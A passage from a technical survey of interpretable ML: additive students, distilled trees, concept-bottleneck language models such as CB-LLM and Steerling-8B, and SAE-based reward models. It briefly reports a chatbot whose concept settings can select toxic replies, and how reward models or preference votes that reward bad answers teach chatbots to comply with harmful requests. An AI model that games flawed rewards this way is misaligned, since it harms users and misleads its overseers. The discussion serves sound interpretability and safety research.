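The dot product distributes over the sum, so each phrase contributes exactly w·φ(x_i). After training, the builder calculates this number once per phrase and stores it in a dictionary. To classify a text, the classifier looks up its phrases and adds their numbers, without running the language model. Training fits one weight per embedding dimension, however many phrases there are.

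Singh and colleagues used BERT, after fine-tuning it on each dataset, to supply the embeddings. The table gives accuracy.

| Task | Separate weight per phrase | Emb-GAM | Fine-tuned BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of financial news | 85.0% | 92.8% | 98.0% |
| Film reviews (Rotten Tomatoes) | 75.0% | 81.6% | 87.5% |
| Film reviews (SST2) | 82.8% | 86.9% | 92.4% |
| Emotion in tweets | 89.0% | 89.5% | 93.6% |

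Emb-GAM was 4 to 8 points better than separate weights on three tasks and barely better on the tweets, but it remained 4 to 6 points below BERT. Letting BERT handle the half of the texts on which Emb-GAM was least confident brought the average accuracy to within about half a point of BERT's. But a black box then makes the harder half of the decisions.

The features in this model need no faithfulness check, since anyone can see whether a phrase is in the text. But a person can't read all of a dictionary with tens of thousands of entries, only the entries that apply to one text. A phrase also has the same value wherever it appears, so the model can capture "not good" as a single phrase but misses a joke that depends on the previous paragraph. And the dictionary gives each phrase's value without explaining why the language model's embedding led to it.

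### Learning from a black box

So far, the target could be either true outcomes or a black box's outputs. To distil a teacher F into an additive model, called the student, the builder minimises

(1/n) Σ (F(x_j) − h₀ − Σ_i h_i(x_ij))²,

where h₀ is a constant and h_i is the student's curve for feature i. The true outcomes appear nowhere in this formula, so the student learns to copy the teacher's mistakes too.

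The teacher's output can be a hard label, such as "fraud", or a score. A score carries more information, because probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 give the same label. A builder who can see only the teacher's decisions has to use hard labels. With scores, the builder must choose between probabilities and log-odds. Log-odds suit additive models, but they magnify differences between probabilities near 0 or 1. The difference between probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999 is 2.3 on this scale, the same as between 0.5 and 0.91. A student fitted to log-odds may therefore use much of its limited capacity to fit cases where the teacher's probabilities are very close to 0 or 1.

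Distillation also needs inputs on which to query the teacher. New unlabelled inputs are safer than the teacher's own training data, because the teacher may have memorised some of the training outcomes. The builder can also generate synthetic inputs in any quantity, but a generator that draws each feature independently will produce impossible cases, such as a five-year-old who has smoked for 40 years. The teacher's predictions for these cases mean little, yet they influence the student as much as any others. Synthetic queries are harder to create when the head takes concepts as input, because the teacher takes a whole email or X-ray. To query the teacher about a combination of concept values, the builder needs an email or X-ray that has them.

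### A product of two features

A small example shows how much the student depends on the data. Let the teacher be F = x₁x₂, where each input is 0 or 1. In the email filter, this teacher would block a message only if it demands quick action and comes from a mismatched address. If the inputs are independent and each is 1 half the time, the best additive fit is x₁/2 + x₂/2 − ¼.

| x₁ | x₂ | Teacher | Additive student | Error |
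|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −¼ | +¼ |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | ¼ | −¼ |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | ¼ | −¼ |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | ¾ | +¼ |

The student's average squared error is 1/16. The teacher's variance is ¼ × ¾ = 3/16, so the student explains 1 − (1/16)/(3/16), or two thirds, of the variance. Yet with a threshold of ½, the student matches the teacher's class every time, so comparing only their decisions would show perfect fidelity.

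The student is still a wrong description of how the teacher works. In the student, a mismatched address always adds ½ to the score, whereas in the teacher it adds 1 if the message is urgent and nothing otherwise. Adding the pairwise term (x₁ − ½)(x₂ − ½) to the student removes the error completely.

Now suppose x₁ always equals x₂ in the data. The teacher's output then equals either input, and the student ax₁ + (1 − a)x₂ fits perfectly for any a. Different builders could therefore report that only x₁ matters, that only x₂ does, or that both matter equally. The additive student's share of explained variance has risen from two thirds to 100%, although the teacher hasn't changed. The perfect fit fails when someone changes one concept by hand without changing the other. At (1, 0) the student gives a, and at (0, 1) it gives 1 − a, whereas the teacher gives 0 for both.

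### Additive students of neural networks

Tan, Hooker and colleagues (*Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models*, 2018) distilled neural networks trained on five tabular datasets with ordinary, readable features. The main teacher had two hidden layers of 512 units, and the students included additive models, sparse linear models and decision trees. An earlier version of the study, *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2018), also reports the additive students' fidelity.

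In the table below, all columns except the last measure performance on true outcomes. Lower RMSE and higher AUROC are better. The last column is the typical difference between the additive student's output and the teacher's, in log-odds for the three AUROC tasks.

| Task | Teacher | Additive student | Additive with pairs | Sparse linear | Tree | Additive student's distance from teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
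| Bike rentals (RMSE) | 0.38 | 0.98 | 0.60 | 1.39 | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| Loan risk score (RMSE) | 1.91 | 2.35 | 2.13 | 3.45 | 2.66 | 1.74 |
| Telescope signals (AUROC) | 0.941 | 0.908 | 0.908 | 0.869 | 0.914 | 1.78 |
| Pneumonia (AUROC) | 0.822 | 0.822 | 0.822 | 0.821 | 0.794 | 0.35 |
| Credit risk (AUROC) | 0.794 | 0.794 | 0.794 | 0.792 | 0.782 | 0.15 |

On pneumonia and credit risk, the additive student predicted outcomes as well as the teacher, and its predictions stayed fairly close to the teacher's. A difference of 0.15 in log-odds would change a probability of 50% to 54%, and a difference of 0.35 would change it to 59%. On the telescope data, the typical difference would change 50% to 86%. The bike student's predictions were further from its teacher's than the teacher's were from the actual rentals, so the student describes that network poorly. Pairwise terms removed much of the bike student's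 error, mostly because the effect of the hour on rentals depends on the type of day.

Tan and colleagues tested whether distilled curves describe the teacher or only the data by training two networks on examples of an additive function they had invented. The large network's typical error was 0.14 and its student's was 0.12. A network with only eight hidden units and its student both had errors of 0.46, and this student's curves had visibly different shapes. An additive model trained directly on the data had an error of 0.02. The distilled curves therefore reproduced each network's errors.

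This makes the curves useful for auditing. In the credit data, risk was supposed to fall steadily with the number of months since a person last opened an account, but the student's curve rose. Tan and colleagues then varied that feature directly in the network's input, and the network's prediction rose in 70% of cases. This check matters because the curve alone might have been misleading.

When features are correlated, the student can split one feature's effect across several curves. In another experiment, Tan and colleagues doubled the bike rentals at temperatures between 15 and 18, changed nothing else, and retrained the network. A bump appeared in the student's temperature curve, as expected, but also in the curve for how warm the day felt, a feature whose correlation with temperature is 0.988. A reader who looked at either curve alone would underestimate the change.

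The team also tested how well people could use the students. Fifty people with some training in machine learning each answered questions about one student of the bike network. Among the 24 who saw a model with five features, 45% of those with additive curves ranked the features correctly, compared with none of those with a four-level tree. One third of those with the curves found a data error, compared with 8% of those with the tree. Small models were easier to use for simple calculations. Everyone with a two-level tree could work out how a change in temperature would affect the prediction, compared with 14% of those with two curves. Each group had only about 6 to 12 people, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

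### Trees as students

A decision tree represents interactions easily. It can reproduce the product example with three leaves, by splitting on x₁ and then, where x₁ is 1, on x₂. But it handles gradual effects badly, because it has to approximate a slope with many small steps. On the bike data, a tree needed six levels and 64 leaves to be about as accurate as the additive student, and the tree with an error of 0.60 in the table must have been larger.

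Model-based trees put a small linear model in each leaf, so the splits capture interactions and the linear models capture slopes. *Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation* (Herbinger, Dandl and colleagues, 2023) compares four algorithms for growing them. SLIM tries every possible split and keeps the best. GUIDE, MOB and CTree first use statistical tests to choose a feature, then look for the best place to split it.

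In one simulation, the data followed x₁ + 4x₂ + 3x₂x₃ plus a little noise, with all three features spread evenly between −1 and 1. A single linear model can explain 85% of that function's variance. When Herbinger and colleagues distilled a boosted-tree teacher with SLIM, trees with about two leaves explained 96% of the variance in the teacher's predictions. Trees with about 14 leaves explained 99%, but most readers would probably prefer the smaller trees.

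When the effects differed between distinct groups instead, SLIM and GUIDE consistently found four leaves that matched the groups. MOB and CTree often split on the wrong feature and needed many more leaves. Herbinger and colleagues recommend SLIM or GUIDE for finding subgroups. They recommend MOB or CTree, whose trees varied less between runs, for smooth interactions, or an additive model with pairwise terms.

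### Getting the same tree twice

Trees are unstable. Two people who query the same teacher on different synthetic samples may get trees that use different features, and so explain the teacher differently. Zhou, Xu and Hooker (2022), in *A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation*, developed a test of whether the sample is large enough to prevent this.

The method generates many candidate students and groups those with the same structure, which for trees means the same feature at every split. It then compares the best candidate in each group. Let d be the difference in average loss between the best student overall and a rival, and let σ be the standard deviation of that difference across individual inputs. In a new sample of size n, the difference would vary around d with a variance of about 2σ²/n. To keep the chance of the rival winning below 5%, the builder needs

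n > 2 × 1.645² × σ²/d².

If σ is 0.5 and d is 0.01, this comes to about 13,500 queries. Halving d raises it to about 54,000. With several rivals, the method adds up their chances of winning and enlarges the sample until the total is below 5% or the sample reaches a set maximum.

Zhou and colleagues tried this with a random forest, which averages many decision trees, trained to predict whether breast lumps were malignant. They distilled the forest into a three-level tree 100 times, using its hard labels. With 1,000 queries, the most common tree structure appeared in 44% of the runs. With the test and up to 100,000 queries, all 100 runs gave the same structure. On a second cancer dataset, the share of runs with the most common structure rose from 11% to 94%.

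Trees with the same structure can have different split points. The test shows only that another sample would probably lead to the same structure, not whether the tree matches the teacher's predictions well. Retraining the teacher on new patients could still change the explanation.

### Compiling a forest into one tree

If the teacher is an ensemble of decision trees, a single tree can copy its decisions exactly. In *Born-Again Tree Ensembles*, Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer (2020) search for the smallest tree that gives the same class as the ensemble for every possible input. This method could apply to a concept-based system that uses a random forest as its head.

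The method collects every threshold that the ensemble uses and divides the feature space into boxes along them. The ensemble's decision is constant inside each box. The minimum depth of a tree for any region then follows a simple rule:

- If all boxes in the region have the same class, the depth is 0.
- Otherwise, try every threshold that divides the region, find the minimum depth for each side, and take the larger of the two. The answer is 1 plus the smallest such value.

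The algorithm stores the answers for smaller regions and uses bounds to skip many of the possible splits. The problem is still NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Ten features with nine thresholds each divide the input space into ten billion boxes, but Vidal and colleagues found optimal trees for many practical datasets.

A tree that reproduces a forest exactly can be very deep. In the worst case, its depth is the sum of the original trees' depths. *Unboxing Tree Ensembles for interpretability* (2023) notes that born-again trees contain many regions that don't help to classify actual samples. The tree must still match the forest in those regions. Vidal and Ferry describe newer work on shrinking ensembles in which the smaller ensemble must agree with the original only on plausible inputs, or only where the original is confident. Exact translation of this kind is rarely possible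 for neural networks.

### Fitting outcomes, the teacher or both

If the head will make the decisions and reliable outcomes are plentiful, the builder should normally fit it to them. In Tan and colleagues' test with the invented function, training directly on outcomes gave an error of 0.02, while distilling the better network gave 0.12. The gap will often be smaller, because that function suited the additive model perfectly, but a distilled model can easily reproduce its teacher's mistakes.

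Fitting the head to the teacher's outputs is more attractive when there are many inputs but few have known outcomes. A hospital might have 2,000 scans with five years of follow-up and 200,000 without. A teacher network trained on the 2,000 can score the rest, which gives the head far more examples. The head will still replace the teacher, so the hospital should test it on true outcomes from patients that neither model has seen.

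The teacher's outputs are the only suitable target for a surrogate. A head fitted to outcomes may match the teacher merely because both predict well, and it will tend not to reproduce the teacher's characteristic errors, which are often what an auditor most wants to find.

A builder can also use both targets. AnyBottle, for example, chooses its concepts with the teacher's help and then trains the final head on true outcomes. A builder can instead minimise a weighted sum of the two losses, choosing the weighting that best predicts held-out outcomes. This makes sense for a model meant to replace the teacher, but the resulting head is not a clean description of either the teacher or the outcomes.

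An auditor should fit two separate heads to the same features and inputs, one predicting the black box's outputs and the other predicting the actual outcomes, and compare them, as in the Distill-and-Compare method. If a feature has a large effect in the first head but almost none in the second, the black box may be relying on something it shouldn't. Correlated features can produce the same contrast by chance, so before drawing that conclusion, the auditor should refit both heads on resampled data and, where possible, vary the feature in the black box itself.

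## Concept layers inside language models and reward models

A language model's final step is already a linear head, which uses the last layer's activations to score how likely each token in the vocabulary is. People can't interpret this calculation because the activations have no names. Adding a layer of named concepts just before the final step would let a person see which concepts raised or lowered each token's score. But writing takes far more knowledge than any list of concepts covers, so builders usually add unnamed features too. The named concepts then explain only part of each prediction, so the size of that part matters.

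### CB-LLM as a classifier

*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) adapts the label-free CBM from images to text. In its classifier, CB-LLM, ChatGPT lists concepts for each class, 208 to 476 in total for each of four datasets, and a concept layer again feeds a sparse linear head. The main differences are in how the concept layer is trained. A sentence-embedding model, which gives similar vectors to texts with similar meanings, replaces CLIP and scores every text against every concept. A correction then sets a score to zero if it is negative or if the concept belongs to a different class from the text. The concept layer learns to reproduce the corrected scores, and training also updates the weights of the language model beneath it, whereas the label-free CBM keeps its backbone frozen.

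Scoring the largest dataset, with 560,000 texts, took about 1.6 hours. Labelling the concepts in 1,000 texts with Llama 3 8B, an open language model, took 8.8 hours, so the baseline that used these labels had them for only 1,000 texts per dataset. The black box in the table is RoBERTa, a small language model fine-tuned on each task.

| Accuracy | CB-LLM without correction | CB-LLM with correction | Concepts labelled by Llama 3 | Black box |
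|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST2) | 90.1% | 94.1% | 92.7% | 94.6% |
| Yelp reviews | 93.1% | 98.1% | 95.3% | 97.8% |
| News topics (AG News) | 90.1% | 94.5% | 89.7% | 95.1% |
| Encyclopedia topics (DBpedia) | 98.3% | 99.3% | 98.4% | 99.2% |

The corrected model scores within about half a point of the black box and slightly above it on two datasets. Without the correction, it scores below even the Llama-labelled baseline on three of the four datasets.

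The correction uses each text's class label, leaving nonzero scores only for concepts that belong to that class, so the concept layer learns to recognise the class along with the concepts. For example, if a negative review praises the lobster but complains about the bill, its training score for "amazing flavors" becomes zero even though the praise is in the text. The correction therefore builds leakage into the training targets, allowing a shortcut similar to the one that the species-level bird labels allowed.

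Crowdworkers rated how well each concept's name fitted the texts that activated it most, on a scale from 1 to 5. CB-LLM averaged 4.12 and the baseline 2.75, though they tied at 3.47 on film reviews. When workers compared the two models' explanations of a prediction, about half of the judgments favoured CB-LLM. The ratings are encouraging, but because they cover only the texts that activated each concept most, they don't test whether a concept stays near zero on texts where it should be active. The correction makes that error more likely.

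Sun and colleagues also deleted the concept "overpriced" from the Yelp model because, they reasoned, prices depend on taste and location. This changed the model's prediction from negative to positive for 2,726 test reviews. A separate language model found a clear complaint about price in 79% of them, so the concept may have been responding to something else in the other 21%.

### CB-LLM as a writer

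For text generation, the team added the concept layer to Llama 3 8B, next to a layer of unnamed units. Both layers feed the final step, so the unnamed units are a side channel through which the model could write well without using the concepts.

The team addressed this with adversarial training. A linear classifier learns to predict the concept from the unnamed units, while those units learn to make its predictions uniform across the concepts. If the training succeeds, the final step has to get this information from the concept layer. A more complex classifier might still detect traces of the concept that a linear one misses.

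The concepts were the datasets' classes, which ranged from two kinds of sentiment to 14 encyclopedia topics. To test control, the researchers set one concept to 100 and the others to zero, had the model write 100 tokens without a prompt, and used another classifier to check whether the text matched the concept. The last two columns give perplexity, which measures how poorly an ordinary Llama 3 model predicts the text. Lower values suggest more fluent text.

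| Dataset | Matches with adversarial training | Matches without it | Perplexity, CB-LLM | Perplexity, fine-tuned Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 (2 classes) | 82% | 57% | 116 | 85 |
| Yelp (2 classes) | 95% | 69% | 13.0 | 6.6 |
| AG News (4 classes) | 85% | 52% | 18.3 | 12.5 |
| DBpedia (14 classes) | 76% | 21% | 37.6 | 41.5 |

Without adversarial training, the concept layer still recognised the topic of existing DBpedia texts 99.3% of the time, but setting a topic by hand worked only 21% of the time. A concept can therefore be an accurate detector and still have little influence on what the model writes. Sun and colleagues describe the generated text as similar in fluency to the black-box model's, but on Yelp its perplexity was nearly double.

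They also trained a chatbot with four concepts. Two indicate whether a request is benign or harmful, and two set whether the reply is benign or toxic. Anyone who controls these settings can choose toxic replies. The chatbot classified almost every test request correctly, and its replies followed the chosen setting 91% of the time.

### Steerling-8B

Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model released in February 2026, has 33,732 concepts, compared with at most 14 for CB-LLM when writing freely. It is a diffusion language model, which fills in masked tokens, several at a time, instead of writing strictly from left to right. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes how Guide Labs trained it from scratch with the concept layer in place.

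The company created the concept list by having a language model attach about 500 million short tags to 44 million passages, then clustering and merging similar tags into concepts. It then trained a smaller model to label all 11 billion passages of the training data. Nine people looked at the words most typical of 100 of the concepts. They found a recognisable idea in 55% of their judgments and incoherent or noisy words in 17%. Where they did recognise an idea, the machine-written names fit well. In a blind comparison covering 34 concepts, raters scored those names 3.98 out of 5 for fit, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people.

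Each label records only whether a concept occurs somewhere in a passage, so the model has to learn which tokens express it. If the model gives the concept a probability k_t at each token t, the concept's probability for the whole passage is 1 − Π(1 − k_t). For example, a passage with two tokens at 0.5 and the rest at 0 gets 0.75. Training compares this passage probability with the label.

Steerling splits the last layer's activations h into three parts:

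h = k̂ + û + ε

Here k̂ is the sum of the known concepts' vectors, each multiplied by how active the concept is. The second part, û, is the same kind of sum over 101,196 discovered concepts, which the model learns without labels. The residual, ε, is whatever remains. Since the final step is linear, the score of any token y splits in the same way:

score(y) = k̂·w_y + û·w_y + ε·w_y,

where w_y holds the final step's weights for that token. A known concept with activation k_i and vector K_i adds k_i(K_i·w_y) to the score. In the finished model at most 32 known and 128 discovered concepts are active at a token, so each score has up to 160 concept terms plus the residual.

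This decomposition is exact, as Guide Labs stresses, but only because ε is defined as h minus the other two parts. The three parts would add up to h even if the concept vectors were random. How much the decomposition explains depends on how much of the score comes from concepts with trustworthy names.

### How much passes through the known concepts

The developer measures this with a figure called concept contribution:

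(|k̂·w_y| + |û·w_y|) / (|k̂·w_y| + |û·w_y| + |ε·w_y|)

It averages 0.876 for the final model. The release announcement, Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), reports over 84%. Both figures count known and discovered concepts together, so they give only an upper limit on the known concepts' share. At 0.876, known concepts could carry 80% of the prediction or only 5%. The discovered concepts' share may well be large, since there are three times as many of them and they learn to reconstruct whatever the known ones miss. Anyone who runs the model can measure the split with a notebook in its public code, Guide Labs' *Steerling*, which separates the three parts for each token.

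Even the combined figure can overstate the concepts' role in the score, because it ignores signs. Suppose that for one token the known concepts add 2 to the score, the discovered concepts subtract 2 and the residual adds 1. The concept contribution is 4/5, or 80%, but the known and discovered concepts cancel out, so the whole net score comes from the residual.

An earlier version of the design, described in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025), had no residual and sent every prediction through known or discovered concepts. The company later trained billion-parameter models with and without a residual. On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning where guessing gives 25%, the model without a residual scored about 31%, compared with 36% for the other. The release announcement nevertheless reports that removing the residual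 from the finished Steerling had little effect on several benchmarks. The two results are compatible because training had randomly switched the residual off to discourage reliance on it, and the discovered concepts were still available after its removal.

Discovered concepts are named afterwards, from the tokens whose scores they raise most. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) includes some easily recognised examples, such as British spelling, numbers written as words, and broken Unicode characters. On the company's own measure of coherence, known concepts mostly score 0.35 to 0.45 and discovered ones 0.20 to 0.30, although a language model rated the two groups about equally crisp. In practice, discovered concepts are much like SAE features, and their names need the same checks.

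### What the concept layer costs, and whether it gives control

Guide Labs trained smaller models with and without the concept layer and concluded that it imposes a small, fixed offset, not a penalty that grows with scale. However, the reported shifts are in the exponents that describe how fast the loss falls as computing power increases, and when two exponents differ, the gap between the models changes with scale. In these fits the loss falls faster with the concept layer, but the company thinks part of this apparent advantage arises because the full concept library overloads the smallest models. The library takes up about 89% of the parameters in a 10-million-parameter model and 4% in Steerling.

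Steerling used roughly 250 times as much computing power as the largest of these experiments. Its loss was 2.72, compared with a predicted 2.61, so the extrapolation was fairly accurate.

Steerling averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, 6.2 points below the average of six open models of similar size that were trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. It beat LLaMA 2 7B (48.2%) but trailed OLMo 2 7B (67.3%) by almost 16 points. On MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge, Steerling scored 46.4%, while four of the six scored between 64% and 66%. The other models also differ in their data and training, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap is due to the concepts.

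Although the sum could be read, the model was not easy to control. After the main training run, the developers added a concept's vector to the activations and had a language model grade the resulting text from 0 to 2 for the concept's presence and for writing quality. The concept came through more strongly than when they described it in the prompt (1.07 against 0.91), but the writing was much worse (0.97 against 1.59). About a third of the concepts never activated at any strength, which the company associates with rarer concepts. Extra training on text with injected concepts raised the scores to 1.25 for the concept and 1.06 for quality, but quality was still well below that of prompting.

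Suppressing a concept had side effects too. Subtracting the vector for publishing lowered the scores of "ISBN" and "Publisher" but raised those of "problem" and "breakpoints", because the vector contributed negatively to those scores. The developers now subtract only a concept's positive contributions.

A forum post, also titled *Steerling-8B*, objects that training the concepts to match labels could make a model look interpretable even if the named concepts have no causal effect on its decisions. The additive design partly answers this objection, because an active concept enters the score. But it doesn't establish that the effect is large, or that the name covers everything the concept encodes. Guide Labs gives the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender, where the label would mislead even if the concept's contribution to the score were calculated correctly. All the measurements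 of Steerling here come from its developer, and none directly gives the known concepts' share.

### Reward models

A reward model takes a question and an answer and returns one number rating the answer. Developers use these scores to train chatbots, so if the reward model gives high scores to something for a bad reason, the chatbot may learn to produce more of it. The reward model is trained on pairs of answers in which somebody preferred one to the other. If the answers score r_a and r_b, the predicted probability that the person prefers the first is σ(r_a − r_b), where σ is the formula the email filter uses to turn a score into a probability.

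Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built a reward model called SARM whose score is a weighted sum of SAE features. They trained an SAE on the middle layer of a Llama 3 model, using only the last token of each sentence in the hope of capturing what the sentence means as a whole. They then discarded all the layers above, froze the SAE's encoder, and trained the lower layers and a linear head on 80,000 preference pairs. The reward is

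r = Σ w_i z_i,

where z_i is the value of feature i and w_i is its weight.

For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the SAE has about 65,000 features, and up to 192 are active for each answer, which is a lot of terms to read. The layers below the SAE change after it has learned its features, so a feature's meaning may drift. The names still describe the features' final meanings, because GPT-4o wrote them from texts that activated the features in the finished reward model.

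Many of the weights have sensible signs. A feature for calculation and programming raises an answer's score, and one for harmful actions and advice lowers it. But the examples for a feature named "ethical considerations" include the sentence "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask," so SARM may be rewarding stock politeness rather than ethics.

On RewardBench 2, a set of tests for reward models, the largest SARM scored 73.6, ahead of GPT-4.1 at 72.3 and Skywork-Llama-8B, a conventional reward model, at 71.8. It scored lower than Skywork on safety, at 91.3 against 94.2. Two smaller SARMs built on a 3-billion-parameter Llama scored 62.5 and 64.2. Replacing the largest model's pretrained SAE encoder with a randomly initialised layer of the same size lowered its overall score to 68.4, so the SAE features help.

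To test whether editing works, Zhang and colleagues multiplied the weight of the feature most associated with safe answers by a constant. Rewards for good answers to safety questions rose, and other rewards barely changed. The rise is partly guaranteed by arithmetic, because multiplying a weight by a constant a changes the reward by (a − 1)w_i z_i, which is zero wherever the feature is inactive. The test is informative because it shows that the feature seldom affected other answers. Zhang and colleagues report only shifted distributions, not how often the edit changed which answer was preferred, and they did not train a chatbot on the edited rewards to see whether it became safer.

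SparseRM, another design from 2025, keeps only the SAE directions that seem relevant to people's preferences. It measures how strongly an answer's activations point along each direction and passes those measurements to a small head. This leaves far fewer numbers to inspect than in SARM, but the builder has to decide beforehand which directions are relevant.

The same tools can show what is in the preference data before anyone trains a reward model on it. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) uses SAEs to find and describe the differences between paired answers that predict which one people choose. Across seven datasets, a small number of described features accounted for most of what black-box models could predict. Preferences varied with the setting, and Reddit users liked jokes and informality while the annotators of two other datasets disliked them. Users of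 LMArena, a website where people vote on chatbots' answers, tended to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic replies. Training a chatbot on those votes unexamined would teach it to comply with harmful requests. Relabelling the harmful examples made the resulting model considerably safer without hurting its general performance.

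## Measuring how much accuracy is lost

The accuracy gap between Steerling-8B and other models of its size doesn't show how much its concept layer reduces accuracy, because the models differ in other ways. To estimate the accuracy lost to interpretability, a builder needs to compare two models that differ only in whether a person can interpret them.

### A fair comparison

The interpretable model and the black-box model it is compared with should share a backbone. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) compares concept bottleneck models (CBMs) on several image networks with linear probes, which are linear classifiers on the same networks' embeddings. On ImageNet100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, a CBM on a newer network (Perception Encoder) was 95.8% accurate and that network's own probe was 96.6% accurate, so the bottleneck lowered accuracy by less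 than one point. Comparing the same CBM with the probe on an older network (ResNet-50), which was 91.3% accurate, would wrongly suggest that the bottleneck added 4.5 points. The paper's comparison with the older label-free CBM on CIFAR-100 has the same problem. The new model scored 92.5% and the older one 65.1%, but much of that lead may come from the newer backbone.

Both models also need the same training and test examples and similar tuning effort. A linear probe is a convenient baseline, but fine-tuning the whole network often gives a more accurate black box, so a gap measured against a probe can understate the loss in accuracy. Small test sets add noise to the comparison. On the skin-lesion data that De Santis and colleagues used, with about 1,500 test images, sampling error alone can move an accuracy of 79% by two points either way.

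A small drop in average accuracy can hide a large drop for one group. Suppose a clinic tests two models on 900 harmless moles and 100 melanomas. The black box classifies 810 moles and 80 melanomas correctly, for an accuracy of 89.0%. The readable model classifies 828 moles and 60 melanomas correctly, for an accuracy of 88.8%, but it misses 40 melanomas where the black box misses 20.

De Santis and colleagues reported both ordinary and balanced accuracy on skin lesions. Their mechanistic CBM lost 6.6 points of ordinary accuracy and 5.2 points of balanced accuracy, so the loss was not concentrated in the rare types of lesion. A hospital would also need results by age, sex and skin tone, which averages over types of lesion can't provide.

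### The number of effective concepts

A model that uses hundreds of concepts per prediction has an advantage over one that uses five. Srivastava and colleagues introduced the number of effective concepts (NEC) to make such comparisons fair. For a linear head with C classes and k concepts,

NEC = (1/C) Σ_i Σ_j 1{W_ij ≠ 0},

where W_ij is the weight of concept j for class i, and 1{…} is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. This is the average number of nonzero weights per class. If three classes use four, five and six concepts, the NEC is 5.

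Srivastava and colleagues reach a target NEC by fitting the head with a series of sparsity penalties, choosing the version closest to the target, and deleting its smallest weights until its NEC matches. They report accuracy at an NEC of 5 and the average accuracy over six NEC values from 5 to 30.

Accuracy reported without this count is misleading because users usually see only the few largest contributions. Srivastava and colleagues tested how much the rest matter by keeping only the five largest weights for each bird species. This changed 49% of the label-free CBM's predictions and 81% of LaBo's, but only 0.1% of the predictions of VLG-CBM, which already had an NEC of 5. A top-five list for either of the first two models would omit concepts that often decide the outcome. They also proved that a head with no limit on NEC can do well with random concepts.

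The number of concepts that contribute to a prediction can change how methods compare. De Santis and colleagues fixed this number, counting concepts separately for each prediction. With five concepts, their model reached 73.7% accuracy on birds, compared with 58.1% for the label-free concept bottleneck model. Averaged over settings from 5 to 30 concepts, the accuracies were closer, at 74.2% and 71.1%.

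They prefer this measure because NEC is too strict when there are few classes. With three classes, an NEC of 5 allows at most 15 concepts in the whole model. But a model may need different concepts to recognise a peeled pineapple and one growing in a field, even if it needs only a few for each photograph.

It also helps to include a sparse version of the black box in the comparison, as *Flexible Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) does at an NEC of about 30. The drop in accuracy from the ordinary black box to the sparse one shows how much is lost by summing only a few terms, and any further drop to the interpretable predictor shows how much is lost by using named concepts.

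A low NEC doesn't guarantee that the concepts' names matter. With a backbone already trained to recognise the bird species, Srivastava and colleagues got 68.9% accuracy from random concepts at an NEC of 5, compared with 53.5% from the label-free CBM.

### CBM-Suite: does the concept list matter?

Tapli and colleagues combined several remedies in a framework called CBM-Suite. The first is a check of the concept list before any training. A vision-language model such as CLIP scores each image against every concept. The method standardises the scores, keeps the 100 highest for each image, and converts them into shares p_j that add up to 1. It then computes their entropy,

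H = −Σ p_j log p_j,

and averages it over the images. Entropy is low when a few concepts stand out and reaches its maximum of 4.61 when all 100 score equally. As a rough guide, e^H is the number of concepts sharing the response, so 3.66 corresponds to about 39 concepts and 4.50 to about 90. A second version averages the scores within each class first, to check whether the concepts suit the task as well as the images.

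The table gives the first version for concepts written for the dataset, terms from a Wikipedia article on Roman law, and random strings of letters. SAIL is another vision-language model.

| Concept list | ImageNet100, SAIL | Birds, SAIL | Scenes, SAIL | ImageNet100, CLIP | Birds, CLIP | Scenes, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written for the dataset | 3.66 | 4.31 | 3.08 | 4.48 | 4.46 | 4.48 |
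| Roman law | 4.50 | 4.49 | 4.51 | 4.48 | 4.42 | 4.47 |
| Random strings | 4.57 | 4.55 | 4.57 | 4.56 | 4.54 | 4.56 |

With SAIL, the suitable lists score clearly better. Tapli and colleagues report a clear separation for every model, but with CLIP the Roman law terms score as well as the proper concepts on ImageNet100 and slightly better on birds and scenes. The measure seems useful for rejecting a clearly unsuitable list if the builder first confirms that it works with the chosen vision-language model. It is less useful for editing a list. When a quarter of the bird concepts were random strings, random strings made up 17.9% of the concepts the team removed using the measure, compared with 13.7% when the team removed concepts at random.

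### The linearity problem

Many recent CBMs compute concept values with a linear layer W_c and feed them to a linear head W_f. For an embedding z, the prediction is

W_f(W_c z) = (W_f W_c)z = Wz,

which is an ordinary linear classifier on the embedding. Suppose an embedding has two numbers, z₁ and z₂, and the "concepts" are z₁ + z₂ and z₁ − z₂. A head that wants z₁ gives each concept a weight of ½, whatever their names are. The ImageNet100 list had 4,751 concepts, more than the 2,048 dimensions of ResNet-50's embedding, so only a sparse head could have limited the result.

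Tapli and colleagues confirmed this by training linear CBMs with Roman law terms or random strings as the concepts. Both sets gave more than 85% accuracy on ImageNet100. To fix this, they compute the concept values with two linear layers with a ReLU between them, so the calculation no longer collapses into a single matrix. With this change, replacing the proper concepts with random strings lowered accuracy by about 25 points.

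The change also reduced the model's accuracy, so the team used distillation to recover some of it. With the linear probe as the teacher, they trained the head on both the true classes and the probe's scores, adding a penalty that encourages sparsity. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet100, where the probe reached 91.3%.

| Concept layer | Without distillation | With distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 88.0% | 90.4% |
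| With ReLU | 82.3% | 85.6% |

The ReLU lowered accuracy by 5.7 points and distillation recovered 3.3, after which the model was still 5.7 points below the probe. On Places365, a scene dataset, distillation raised accuracy from 33.6% to 35.4%, still far below the probe's 47.3%.

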